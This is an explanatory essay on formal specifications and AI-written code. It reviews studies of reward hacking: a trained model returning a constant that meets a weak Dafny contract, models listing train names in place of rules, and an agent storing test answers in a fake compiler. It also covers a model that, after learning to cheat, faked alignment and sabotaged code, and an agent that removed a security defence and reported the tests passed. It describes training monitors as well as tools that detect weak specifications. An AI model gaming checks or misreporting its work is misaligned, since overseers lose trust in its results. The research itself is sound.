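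Some of these 134 repairs may be correct. The auditor treated the official repair as the standard, but a vague bug report may allow several behaviours, and the official repair has only one of them. OpenAI's engineers had found that many tests in this collection reject correct solutions, some for this reason. However, the auditor could only search for differences and may have missed some. The result is good evidence that the tests leave a lot unchecked, but weaker evidence about the number of bugs.

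Ma and colleagues mainly set out to give each of the 500 problems a formal specification. In one problem, a plotting library cuts off part of a histogram. The specification requires the box around the plot to contain every point and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second condition, an enormous box would satisfy the specification.

A model wrote these reference specifications with access to the official repair and the hidden tests. For a specification to be accepted, the repaired program had to verify against it and the original faulty program had to fail. The specification also had to pass an audit in which several models tried to find correct programs that it rejected or incorrect ones that it accepted. The researchers read only some of the 500 results themselves, so these specifications may contain errors too.

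### Writing the specification is the hard part

Claude did much worse when it had to write a specification from only the bug report and the code. Three model auditors examined each specification and tested candidate programs in the verifier. To pass, a specification needed approval from a majority of the auditors on five criteria. On average, 56 percent passed across three verification languages, ranging from 46 to 61 percent.

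Most of the failures were specifications that were too weak. In 42.5 percent of cases, the specification covered only some of the functions that the repair had to change and left the others unconstrained. Ma and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean only this kind of coverage, which is narrower than requiring exactly what people want. About 13 percent of the specifications were too strong and excluded the intended behaviour. Very few were too weak about the functions they did cover.

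Model auditors can raise false alarms, which would make these rates too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 formal problems, many with known errors. GPT-5.2, in its reasoning mode, found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its alarms were correct. The auditors in SWE-Proof are also models, but they could run programs and vote, so their verdicts are probably better, though they may still include false alarms.

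When Claude checked its program against a specification it had written itself, 83.8 to 85.6 percent of its repairs passed the hidden tests, about the same as with no specification. With the reference specification, 94.0 to 96.2 percent passed. Ma and colleagues conclude that producing a correct specification is the bottleneck for verified code.

The conclusion seems right, but the size of the gain partly reflects extra information. The reference specifications identify which functions to change, and giving Claude that information alone raised its success rate to 88.2 percent. Their author had also seen the hidden tests, so the specifications may settle details that those tests check but the bug report leaves open. Specifications written in structured English helped even more than the formal ones, with 97.8 percent of repairs passing. So the benefit came from knowing what the repair should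 do, which didn't require formal language.

The formal language adds a condition that a verifier can check. Ma and colleagues go further and argue that only formal specifications close the gap that tests leave. Under a stricter check, the success rate with the English specification fell to 80 percent, while the rate with the formal ones stayed at about 94 percent. But an auditor searched the repairs based on English for any difference from the official repair, whereas those based on formal specifications had to meet the reference specification and match the program that Claude had verified. If a reference specification leaves some behavior unspecified, a repair could pass the second check and fail the first.

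SWE-Proof also shows that passing a check can be a good sign for the specification when the check was written independently of it. The auditors rejected 92.3 percent of Claude's own specifications for problems that it failed to solve, but only 50.5 percent for problems where its repair passed the hidden tests. Passed work had the worse specifications in the illustrative calculation but not here, because other people had written the hidden tests, and a weak specification from Claude did not make them easier to pass. Some of the gap between the two rates is probably due to hard problems, which make both the specification and the repair more likely to go wrong.

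## What happens when an AI system is optimised against the check?

If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. A programmer will almost certainly write a function that sorts anyway. The missing condition, that the output contain the same elements as the input, does little harm as long as the programmer is trying to do the task and uses the specification only to catch mistakes.

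Optimisation removes that protection. A search tries many candidates and keeps the ones the verifier accepts, so it treats the empty-list program the same as any other program that passes. Training goes further by changing the model itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each task several times, an automated verifier scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the method's appeal is that no person has to grade the attempts.

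The danger is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check without doing the task it was meant to measure. A model can do this without planning to cheat. It only has to find, by chance, a shortcut that passes the check more often than doing the task properly.

### How training amplifies a shortcut

Keeping only work that passes favours weak specifications even when done once, and training repeats the selection. Suppose developers repeatedly retrain a model on its own accepted answers, and the model then uses each strategy as often as it appeared among those answers. If a shortcut passes with probability *w* and a genuine attempt with probability *p*, each round multiplies the odds of a shortcut by *w*/*p*.

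Suppose a shortcut always passes the check, genuine attempts pass half the time, and the model initially uses the shortcut in 1 percent of attempts. One round of optimisation raises that share to about 2 percent, which hardly anyone would notice. The share is 56 percent after seven rounds and 91 percent after ten. If the task is so hard that genuine attempts pass only one time in ten, the share reaches 91 percent after three rounds.

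Real training is messier than this, but the calculation explains why, in the experiments below, shortcuts can stay rare for a long time and then take over quickly, and why they do best on hard tasks. It also shows that training can't reinforce a shortcut the model never tries.

### When a measure leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when it does harm to optimise a measure that omits some of what people value. In their model, people care about *L* qualities of the world, but the system's objective mentions only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. The main assumptions are:

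- more of any quality is always better for people
- resources are limited, and more of any quality uses up more of them
- the system keeps going until its measure is as high as it can get.

If such a system reaches a stable state, every quality left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose one of these qualities were still above its minimum. The system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured quality. That would raise the measure, so the measure could not yet have been at its maximum.

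For example, suppose a system splits 10 units of effort between a measured quality *m* and an unmeasured quality *u*, and the value to people is √*m* + √*u*.

| Measured | Unmeasured | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A system that starts at the top row and raises the measured quality helps people at first. Anyone who checked it early would see the measure and the value rise together and might conclude that the measure was sound. After the even split, every further gain on the measure makes people worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a content recommender that optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores diversity and community well-being.

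The loss in the table is limited because the unmeasured quality can't go below zero. Under a second theorem, optimisation will eventually push the value people get below any given level, however low, if the unmeasured quality can drop far enough and gains in one quality can't make up for losses in another indefinitely. If value were *m* + *u*, moving a unit from one to the other would leave value unchanged, and the theorem would not apply.

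The result applies only partly to verifiers. A pass/fail check creates less pressure than a score that can always go higher, because a program that already meets its specification can't earn more reward. Improving one quality of software also doesn't always worsen another. Making a sort correct, for example, doesn't make it leak data. But a model's effort is limited too, and training doesn't reward it for work on anything the specification leaves out.

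*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is a theoretical study of fixed objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the system reached them. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that optimises almost any such objective produces a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour stays safe. To avoid this through the objective alone, designers would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, a system with the right limits on its capabilities does useful work.

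Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix the objective. Their examples of catastrophe involve systems with great power over the world, such as a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. A model that writes one function and submits it to Dafny has far less power. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about combining wide powers with a fixed check than about the check itself.

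### A correct verifier that rewarded constants

The clearest training evidence for formal specifications comes from an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026). Tan trained the small open model Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) to write verified programs in Dafny. The tasks came from the collection by Bursuc and colleagues, with 618 for training and 265 held out. The model wrote eight programs for each task. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Any program that changed the contract or switched off verification earned 0.

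The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Because of the partial credit, 0.581 is not exactly the pass rate, but even if every program that failed to verify had earned 0.1, at least 53 percent of the programs must have verified.

Tan then read what the model had written for the five held-out tasks whose outputs the system had logged. In one of them, Cowbell Packing, the program receives two whole numbers and a list and has to work out the answer to a packing problem. The contract asks only that the result not be negative:

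`ensures result >= 0`

The trained model's solution was

`result := 0;`

Dafny correctly accepted the program. The verifier had no bug, and the model had not changed the contract, so the safeguards against tampering had nothing to detect. During training, the logged programs also became shorter and more alike, which is consistent with the model having found a few templates that work.

In a second, less clear-cut example, the contract for a task about farm area included a helper function with the formula for the answer, and the model called that function. Tan counts this as exploiting the specification. It defeated the purpose of the training, which was to teach the model to write algorithms, but a user who wanted the area would have been satisfied. The same shortcut is possible under de Moura's suggestion to use a slow program as the specification for a fast one. A program that calls the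 slow one would meet that specification without being any faster.

Partial credit can also cause problems. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that a system can go badly wrong if its reward treats a step towards the goal as even slightly valuable in itself. The policy that earns the most reward is then to stay at that step and never finish. Compiling is such a step, and Tan did see outputs drift towards programs that compiled but didn't verify. This was probably a minor effect, though, given how many programs did verify.

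Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from weak contracts. But they show that weak contracts can contribute to improvement with a real verifier and ordinary benchmark tasks, and that this cannot be detected from a rising reward curve.

### Lists in place of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with logic puzzles, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A verifier that only checks whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly will accept this list, even though it explains nothing and can't classify a new train.

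To detect such lists, the researchers checked each answer twice, once on the original puzzle and once on a copy in which every train and car had a new name. A real rule works on both. A list of names fails on the copy. These are the numbers of answers that passed the first check and failed the second, out of 1,000 puzzles:

| Model | Shortcuts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
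| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| OLMo-3 32B and 7B | 0 |
| Three Ministral-3 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three other OpenAI chat models | 0 |

Most of the shortcuts were on the harder puzzles. Some models made the list look like a rule by putting the names of individual cars where a property such as colour should be.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, but the table supports a weaker claim. Every model that took shortcuts had such training, or probably did in the case of OpenAI's models, since OpenAI doesn't publish its methods. Both OLMo-3 models also had it but took no shortcuts. The comparison between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 is the most informative, because OLMo-3.1 had a longer run of the same kind of training and took shortcuts.

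The researchers also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, in runs that differed only in the verifier. The first copy earned its reward on the original puzzles and the second on the renamed ones. In the first run, the scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until around step 250. After that, the score on the original puzzles kept rising while the score on the renamed ones levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second run, the two scores stayed together throughout.

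So a small change to the check removed the incentive to take this shortcut, but renaming can't remove every shortcut. An answer could describe each eastbound train by its full set of features, such as "a short red car followed by a long blue one". It would still pass after renaming, even though it isn't a general rule. The second run used renaming both as the reward and as the test for shortcuts, so the test would not have detected a model that had learned to do this.

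### Visible and hidden tests

Search can produce reward hacking without any training. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. Each agent received a written description and a set of visible tests, and could revise its program repeatedly. The visible tests covered one feature at a time. A hidden set combined the same features, as real use would, without adding any requirement that the description didn't already contain. The measure of reward hacking is the difference between the two pass rates:

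gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the hidden tests were a much better guide to which programs worked. With Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the average gap between visible and hidden test scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the search chose which version to improve next. Large gaps were more common in larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

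In the most striking case, an agent wrote a C "compiler" that looked up each visible test program's output in a stored table. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search selected programs by their score on the visible tests, so it was bound to discard the genuine compiler in favour of the table, whatever led the agent to write the table.

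Such exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent built features that worked individually but failed when combined. One database program handled joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups in separate pieces of code that did not share information. It passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues agree that this is not deliberate but still count it as reward hacking. It seems better to treat the gap between visible and hidden test results as a measure of how far the visible tests overstate quality. Some of the gap comes from optimising against the visible tests, and some exists because combining features is hard. That difficulty would also explain why weaker models had larger gaps.

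### Does cheating spread?

A model that learns to exploit its checks can also start to misbehave in settings those checks don't cover. Anthropic researchers reported an example in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid and colleagues first told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through training documents or instructions, and then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in settings unrelated to those tasks. For instance, it pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research code.

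Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three remedies were effective: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the third, the model still cheated, but the behaviour no longer spread. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model something general about how to act only when it breaks the rules.

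The researchers had deliberately supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen without their intervention. But a small amount of exposure may be enough. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment, Countdown-Code, in which cheating in 1 percent of the examples a model first learned from led to severe reward hacking in later training with verifiable rewards.

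The model that returned 0 for Cowbell Packing broke no rule, because the contract was too weak to exclude its answer. The Anthropic experiment concerned cheating, so it doesn't settle whether legitimate but useless answers spread in the same way as forbidden ones.

### Can a proof be gamed?

De Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" holds for the proof step. If the statement is fixed and the verifier is sound, optimisation cannot get a false claim accepted. But if a proof exploited a kernel fault, like those found in Lean in 2026, training would reward it like any other proof.

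Proof also rules out a class of shortcuts that work against tests. The C compiler with stored answers succeeded because the visible tests were finite, but a table of answers can't satisfy a condition on every program a user might write. Similarly, a list of named trains would fail if the specification required a rule that worked for trains nobody had mentioned.

The claim fails for the specification. `result := 0` comes with a correct proof that covers every valid input. When proof replaces tests, a system can exploit conditions that nobody wrote instead of inputs that nobody tested. A sound verifier even has a disadvantage here, because its training signal is perfectly consistent. If a contract is too weak, every useless answer that meets it always earns full marks. A noisy human grader would probably have rejected the constant immediately.

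Tan points out that training with a verifier removes the need for a learned model of what people want, but the difficulty of designing the reward remains, now in writing the specification.

### Can better tasks close the gap?

These may be faults in particular tasks, which developers can fix or remove, and a good deal of evidence supports this view. Changing the names in the train puzzles removed the shortcut that the researchers were looking for. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9.

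Tan tried removing the bad tasks by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate all the Dafny tasks in the collection by Bursuc and colleagues for difficulty, faithfulness to the English description, and how much of the solution they gave away. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 were kept. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the source he had first trained on were kept, though some of those removed were just too easy.

Training on the remaining tasks was much harder. The average held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and had dropped to 0.097 by the end. Part of the reason lies in how the training method learns. It compares the eight attempts at a task with each other, so it learns something only if they receive different rewards. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the reward is simply pass or fail, the chance that a task is informative is

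1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

This is over 99 percent for *p* = 1/2 and below 8 percent for *p* = 1/100. Weak contracts had made many successes easy, and without those contracts most groups of attempts probably contained only failures.

A later run did better, with a 30-billion-parameter model that ended up solving 31.1 percent of the held-out tasks. The model could see Dafny's error messages and had up to four attempts. Because the larger model, the error messages and the extra attempts were all introduced at once, we can't tell which of them helped. The error messages themselves were probably not the reason, since 87 of the 90 successes in the logged held-out runs came on the first attempt.

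When Zhao and colleagues made the visible tests more demanding, the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. On several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the agents lacked the ability, and not just the incentive, to build the full program.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, argues against the reply but contains the strongest results for it. It describes training on repairs to real software, with the projects' tests as the verifier. The team had a model inspect each task and remove those with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. Training on the filtered tasks gave better results on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third.

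Filtering tasks didn't stop the model from looking for the answer elsewhere, for example by finding the published repair online. Such retrieval occurred in only about 4 percent of attempts during training, but 72 percent of those attempts passed, against 60 percent overall. Attempts that tampered with the tests or the scoring system passed less often than average, perhaps because the team had already closed the easiest routes. The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of what the model did, including the commands it ran and the files and sites it opened, and lowers the reward for suspicious behaviour. The results, averaged over the three benchmarks, were:

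| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no suspicious behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, with suspicious behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

An ordinary test report would give the total pass rate, and by that measure the monitor made the model worse. A team that looked only at the pass rate would have kept the model that cheated in about two of every five successes.

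These numbers have the same weakness as the renamed puzzles. The team used the same monitor to shape the training and to flag suspicious attempts, so the 0.56 percent leaves out any shortcut the monitor misses. To address this, the team had a model review new attempts at intervals and add any new kind of shortcut to the monitor's list, because a stronger model may use shortcuts that didn't appear in the first review.

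*The Verification Horizon* draws its main conclusion from this experience: no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding the check alongside the model. This resembles the second remedy proposed by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who show that people can benefit from optimising an incomplete measure if they keep revising it as the world changes. *The Verification Horizon* reports a similar pattern in web design. When a model judge saw only the code and screenshots, the model in training learned to write longer and longer code to get higher scores. A judge that operated the page in a browser gave better results without this problem.

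The conclusion is convincing for tests, monitors and judges, but too strong as a universal claim. The paper supports it with Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. But a sound verifier doesn't have to decide every case, since it may reject correct programs that come without a proof.

If the specification is also faithful, a stronger model has no gap to find. The textbook specification for sorting numbers will be no easier to exploit in ten years, as long as people care only about the result. A faithful specification can still stop being useful for training, because once every attempt at a task passes, all the attempts earn the same reward and the model learns nothing more from the task.

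## How can a mismatch between specification and intention be found?

No tool can read an intention, so each method compares the specification with another expression of that intention, such as an English requirement, a set of tests or a person's answers to questions. The comparison won't reveal an error that appears in both.

### Reading the specification

The obvious method is to have a programmer read the specification and decide whether it is right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer received the code for ten short functions. Every function came with an English description and an assertion, written by a language model, about its result. The programmers had to assume that the code was correct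 and say whether the assertion described it accurately.

The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and the more experienced programmers did no better.

Suppose one assertion in ten is wrong. Out of 1,000 assertions, readers like these would accept about 665 of the 900 correct ones and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. About 7 percent of the accepted assertions would be wrong, down from 10 percent, but the readers would have rejected about a quarter of the correct ones.

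The function that misled readers most takes two lists and returns the elements they share, in order and without repeats. Only 10 percent of readers noticed that this assertion about its result, `ret`, is wrong:

`ret == sorted([value for value in l1 if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])`

For the lists `[1,1,2]` and `[1,4]`, the correct result is `[1]`. The assertion's right-hand side keeps both copies of 1 from the first list, so the assertion compares `[1]` with `[1,1]` and fails. The assertion is also too weak, because a program that always returns an empty list would pass. If `ret` is empty, no value occurs in it exactly once, so the right-hand side is empty too and the assertion holds.

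Kaufman and colleagues call an assertion correct if it never rejects a right result, so their accuracy figures mostly concern specifications that are too strong. Running the correct code often exposes those anyway. There is less evidence about how well people notice specifications that are too weak, and it isn't encouraging. The correct assertion for the same function requires every returned element to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted without repeats, but an empty list always satisfies it. Participants separately rated how completely each assertion described the function, and their ratings rose only slightly with the number of bugs the assertion could catch (a correlation of 0.18).

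English comments didn't help readers, even when they described the assertion exactly. Readers given comments that left out part of the assertion were less accurate than those given exact comments, and more confident than those given no comments.

The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may make different mistakes. Participants spent only about two minutes on each question. Reviewers with more at stake might take longer, and that could help. Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who missed one.

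### Translating it back into English

Someone who has just read the requirement "remove the first element" tends to read that meaning into the contract. The tool claimcheck, by Amster and colleagues, avoids this by dividing the work between two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 receives only the formal specification and describes it in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares this description with the original requirement, without receiving the formal text. Given the faulty `remove_front` contract, Haiku wrote that the result contains all elements except the last, and Sonnet pointed out that the requirement was to remove the first.

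Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal specification. They created defective pairs by damaging one side of a faithful pair. A judge could score well on these just by noticing which specifications looked edited, so they added 1,029 rewrites that look odd but mean the same as the original, such as "not not *P*" or "true and *P*" in place of a statement *P*.

The score is macro recall, the average of the percentage of faithful pairs accepted and the percentage of defective pairs rejected. Guessing would score 50. The alternatives to claimcheck are a single call that gives Sonnet both texts, and the same call with an added list of harmless rewrites and typical errors.

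| | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

When the first model could see the requirement, the share of defects caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, as one would expect if the model's descriptions drifted towards the requirement.

A higher average does not always mean that fewer defects get through. On Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4 percent of the defective statements, while the single call with the list caught 95.9 percent. The overall score of claimcheck is higher because it accepted about 87 percent of the faithful statements instead of about 70 percent. For 1,000 Lean statements of which 100 are defective, that works out roughly as follows:

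| | False alarms | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Single call with the list | 265 | 4 |
| claimcheck | 113 | 12 |

The single call is the better choice here for someone with time to look into every alarm. If false alarms are a serious problem, claimcheck is better, though it still misses about 12 in 100 defects. On Dafny, claimcheck was better at both catching defects and avoiding false alarms.

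The advantage nearly disappears with the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash. A single call with the list scored between 92.2 and 95.6, and claimcheck came within a point of that in every language. This comparison used a variant of claimcheck that also shows the judge the formal text. With Sonnet, that variant scored 1.4 to 4.5 points lower than the standard version, so the standard version might keep a small lead with Gemini. Even so, a better judge helped more than a different method, since Gemini's single call with the list beat claimcheck with Sonnet in all four languages.

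The planted defects may also make the method look better than it is. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of them negate the original statement, which is easy to spot. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, Mathesis, which used Lean statements written by models and labelled by people. In that comparison, back-translation scored 0.65 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, while a direct judge scored 0.85.

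Even a perfect judge would only compare the specification with the English requirement. If neither mentions who may read a new file, the two texts agree, so the judge would not find the omission.

### Changing the program

Mutation testing looks for omissions by deliberately breaking the program. If the specification says everything that matters, the broken program should fail verification. Ji (2023), in *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, presents a tool called FAST that automates this in three steps:

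1. Make a small change to a verified program, such as replacing a 1 with a 0.
2. Run the verifier on the changed program with the original specification. If it passes, the specification allows something that the original program doesn't do.
3. Run the project's tests on the changed program.

The third step is needed because some of this freedom is deliberate. A specification for sorting, for example, should allow any sorting method. But if the changed program passes verification and then fails a test, whoever wrote the test wanted something the specification leaves out.

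Ji applied FAST to the smart contracts of the Diem Payment Network and to s2n-tls, Amazon's implementation of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Specialists had written extensive specifications for both.

| | Diem | s2n-tls |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the code to change | 404 | 6,772 |
| Changed programs that still verified | 16 | 348 |
| Changed programs examined by hand | 16 | 22 |
| Confirmed blind spots | 13 | 21 |
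| Blind spots that a failed test revealed | 8 | 15 |

In Diem, each account has a sequence number that should go up by one after every transaction. FAST changed the increment from one to zero, and the program still verified. Without the increase, an attacker could resubmit an old transaction and have it accepted. A unit test caught the change, and adding one postcondition fixed the specification.

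In s2n-tls, FAST reversed a check that a pointer is not null, so the program would use the pointer only when it was null, and would then crash. The changed program passed both the proofs and the tests, so a person had to examine the change to find this gap.

For s2n-tls, the proportion of blind spots among the examined changes is weak evidence about the other 326, because Ji gave priority to changes that had failed a test. For Diem, all the surviving changes were examined, and three were harmless. One replaced "greater than or equal to" with "greater than" in code that sets a balance to zero if a withdrawal is at least as large as the balance, and otherwise subtracts the withdrawal. When the two amounts are equal, subtracting also gives zero, so the changed program behaves exactly like the original. The other two changed behavior that the specification deliberately left open.

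A surviving change can show that a specification is too weak, but not that it is too strong. Mutation also starts from the existing program, so it is unlikely to reveal a mistake if the program, the specification and the tests all reflect the same misunderstanding.

This method also has a practical limit, because proofs about loops usually need hints written for the original code. A changed program may therefore fail verification only because its hints are out of date, which hides a gap in the specification. Models that can write proofs might help by supplying new hints for each changed program.

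### Changing the outputs

Lahiri describes another check, which changes the outputs in test cases instead of changing the program. It needs only tests, so it works before any code exists. The specification should accept an input paired with its correct output and reject the same input paired with a wrong output.

This check found an error in a Dafny specification that GPT-4 had written for finding the shared elements of two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification strong. It required every returned element to be in both lists and ruled out repeats, but it accepted an empty list for any input, as the Python assertions above did. The repair replaced "if an element is in the result, it is in both lists" with "an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists".

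Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, turned the idea into a training reward for models that write specifications for existing Dafny programs. They run the program on an input, record the output, and then have a language model propose plausible wrong outputs. The reward depends partly on how many of these wrong pairs the new specification rejects. One of their examples is a function that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 for an empty list:

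| Input | Wrong output | Specification A | Specification B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[3,1,4,1,5]` | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| `[3,1,4,1,5]` | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| `[3,1,4,1,5]` | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| `[]` | 99 | accepts | accepts |

Specification A covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. Specification B also requires the result to be in the list if the list isn't empty. The program verifies against both, so a reward based only on verification would be the same for both. Here A scores 1/4 and B scores 3/4, which pushes the model towards adding the missing conditions.

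With eight attempts per program, training raised the share of wrong pairs rejected from 21.4 to 27.0 percent for the largest model (7 billion parameters). The share of programs that verified with their new specifications rose from 11.2 to 16.8 percent. Huang and colleagues present these as relative improvements of about 26 and 50 percent, which is correct but makes the results sound better than they are. The reward also has to include verification. When they removed it for a smaller model, the model's specifications rejected more wrong pairs, but fewer of those specifications were true of the program than before training.

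The reward measures how closely a specification fits the program, but the program may not do what people want. If the program has a bug, the model gets a higher reward for describing the bug precisely. The reward can also favour specifications that are too strong. Suppose a program sorts people by age and happens to put Ann before Cem, who is the same age. The test set may include the reverse order as a "wrong" output, and a specification that forbids it then gets a higher reward.

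### A simple program as the specification

Some mismatches are easier to find when the specification for a fast program is a slow, simple program, as de Moura suggests. Anyone can run the simple program on an input and see whether the answer is what they wanted. Many logical conditions can't be checked this way, because they describe the right answer without computing it.

A program has to return one answer even where people have no preference. If the simple program sorts by age by trying one ordering after another, it returns the first acceptable ordering it reaches. A fast program that has to match it on every input must then put Ann and Cem, who are the same age, in the same accidental order. The simple program is therefore too strong a specification, although every answer it gives is right.

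The simple program is also more obviously correct for some tasks than for others. In *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), models wrote executable specifications in Lean from ordinary descriptions. For 180 of 187 short, competition-style tasks, Lean proved the model's specification equivalent to one that people had written. But for a repair involving Punycode, a way of writing international web addresses in basic letters and digits, the specification ran to about 190 lines and implemented the whole encoding algorithm, so few readers could tell at a glance that it was right.

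### Proving that a task is broken

A project often states what people want in both an English description and a set of tests, and the two may contradict each other. A coding agent may then do something harmful to pass the tests. In an example from Biyani and Dvijotham, an agent that had to satisfy a corrupted test removed a security defence that the description had explicitly asked it to keep, then reported that all the tests passed.

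Their system, SpecGuard, looks for such contradictions before an agent starts work:

1. A model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean program that behaves as the description requires.
2. The same model, in a separate role, translates the tests into Lean.
3. In a third role, it connects each test to the Lean program, and Lean checks whether the program gives the result that the test expects.

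Suppose the description asks for a function that removes the first element of a list, but a test expects `[7,8]` from `[7,8,9]`. The Lean program returns `[8,9]`, and Lean can prove that the two results differ. In general, a successful proof establishes that

there is no program *f* that meets both the translated description and the translated tests.

Anyone can recheck this proof without trusting the model. The proof applies to the original task only if both translations and the connection between them are faithful.

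Biyani and Dvijotham tried SpecGuard on 349 software repair tasks after changing the tests to contradict the descriptions. They compared it with a model judge that could inspect the code and tests and gave its verdict by a majority of five votes. The percentages below are for GPT-5.6 Sol in both systems:

| | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction found | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Contradiction proved in Lean | 51.1 | none |
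| Broken task declared fine | 8.1 | 39.8 |
| No verdict | 34.9 | 0 |
| Sound task declared broken | 6.0 | 2.3 |

The judge found slightly more of the contradictions than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's main advantage is that it usually gives no verdict when it can't find a contradiction, while the judge calls the task fine. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8 percent of the contradictions. Of 22 contradictions that arose naturally in public projects, it found nine and proved eight of those, missed one, and gave no verdict on the other twelve.

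Withholding a verdict is sometimes right. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the description never mentioned the behaviour that the changed test checked, so the two could not conflict. Treating every missing verdict as a warning would catch about 92 percent of the broken tasks but would also flag roughly 24 percent of the sound ones.

SpecGuard assumes the description is correct, so it can't find a mistake in the description. If the tests repeat the mistake, they agree with the description and there is no contradiction to prove.

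### Asking the user about examples

Since the people who asked for the work know best what they meant, Lahiri proposes involving them directly. He calls the wider research programme intent formalization, which aims to turn informal wishes into conditions that a machine can check, in as much detail as the project needs. Some projects need only a few tests at the points people are most likely to misunderstand, while others need a full specification and a proof. For some narrow tasks, people can write the specification in a specialised language from which a tool generates correct code.

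People have limited patience, so a system must ask them only useful questions. TiCoder, which Lahiri describes, uses a language model to write several candidate programs and a number of tests. It picks tests on which the candidates differ and shows them to the user, who answers yes, no or undefined. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the answers.

For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", the user might see these tests:

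| Lists | Proposed result | User's answer |
|---|---|---|
| `[1,2,3]` and `[2,3,4]` | `[2,3]` | yes |
| `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` | `[2,2]` | no |

The request didn't specify whether the result could contain repeats, and the second answer establishes that it should not. If each answer rules out half of the remaining interpretations, three answers are enough to choose among eight.

In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84 percent of the time with TiCoder and 40 percent without it. They also found the work less demanding, and the approved tests stayed useful for checking later versions. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so the improvement may differ in a large project.

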